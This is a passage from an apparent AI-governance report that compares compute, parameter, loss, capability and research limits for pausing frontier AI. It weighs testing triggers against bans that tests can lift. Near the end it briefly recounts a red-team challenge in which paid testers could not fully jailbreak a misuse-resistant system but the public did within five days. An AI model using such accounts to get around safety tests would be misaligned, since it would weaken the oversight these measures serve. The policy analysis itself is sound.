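| EU and California thresholds | nothing | all four, with reporting and safety duties | mostly the developer's own figures |
| 100 billion parameters | extra training | the rest | the weight files |
| No loss below the developer's present best | extra training | the rest | every base model's loss on a secret text |
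| Less than 40 per cent success in the network test | retrained model with the new agent software | the rest | repeated attacks with agreed tools and budget |
| Ban on research into better training methods | experiments | extra training; the other two are unclear | code, experiment logs, interviews with staff |
| Inference for outside customers only | all training, and tests of the agent software | writing the software | job logs for all chips |
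| 15 per cent of compute for capabilities R&D | the four together, at 20 per cent | the four without the extra training or without the experiments | the purpose of each job, and a count of all chips |
| Nine-month wait before using a new model in research | small model, because its teacher is too new | extra training; experiments and agent software, if developed with older models | model ages and job logs |
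| Assessed risk below 1 per cent a month | whatever takes the estimate over the limit | the rest | access like an employee's, and expert forecasts |

A cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP per run and falls to a third of its previous level each year would be 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six months, so it would still allow everything.

The extra training breaks the most rules, though it may be the least important of the four activities. It increases the model's compute by less than 7 per cent. If the scaling formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues holds at this size, the training lowers the loss by only about 0.02 per cent, a change an auditor might not be able to measure reliably. The rules that forbid it do so because the model was already very large.

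The agent software raises the model above the danger threshold with almost no training, so limits on compute, parameters or loss don't affect it. The capability limit covers the model combined with the software, but a test might not prove a breach. If the verifier made 200 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the score of 43 per cent would run from about 36 to 50, so the true rate could be under the limit. The experiments may contribute most to the developer's next model, but most of the rules don't restrict them. The research ban and the inference-only rule forbid them, and the 15 per cent cap allows them only within an allowance they share with other work.

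### Limits that trigger tests, and bans that tests can lift

A pause can combine an easily checked, fixed limit with a more accurate test. In one design, a developer that crosses a compute limit must have its model tested, and training stops if the model proves dangerous. In another, training above the compute limit is banned, but the regulator lifts the ban for models that testing shows to be safe.

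The two designs differ in result only when the test gives no clear answer. In the example, where the range is 36 to 50 per cent and the threshold is 40, the developer could continue under the testing design because nobody had shown the model to be dangerous, but would have to stop under a ban because nobody had shown it to be safe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that proving a model lacks an ability is far harder than proving it has one. A ban that tests can lift would therefore stay in place more often than its drafters might expect.

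The testing design depends on a low enough trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. If a dangerous skill can appear as suddenly, tests have to begin well before anyone expects it. A trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP would still miss the 30-billion-parameter model in the example, which took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The regulator could close that gap if it had the power to order tests of models below the trigger, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold. It would also have to order a new test after a major change to agent software.

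Under a ban on large runs, the regulator could test the largest permitted model, raise the cap by a limited factor if the results were good, and then test the next model. A proposed US law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, used a related system of tiers. It would have required developers of smaller models to register them and run standard tests, and developers of larger ones to have a safety plan and a permit before training.

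Finke looks for conditions under which a treaty could raise its compute cap. None of the eight international agreements Finke surveyed names a particular achievement that would end it. Most specify a duration or how a country may withdraw. Finke suggests a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

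Some people would try to meet any such condition without achieving its purpose, and others would try to keep the cap in place after AI had become safe. Even a test run in good faith can make a system look safer than it is. Finke cites a 2025 attempt to build a system that resists misuse. Paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful output in ten set cases. They often succeeded in single cases, but none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A regulator could guard against this by requiring a long public trial before raising the cap, though a public trial might be too dangerous for skills such as weapons design.
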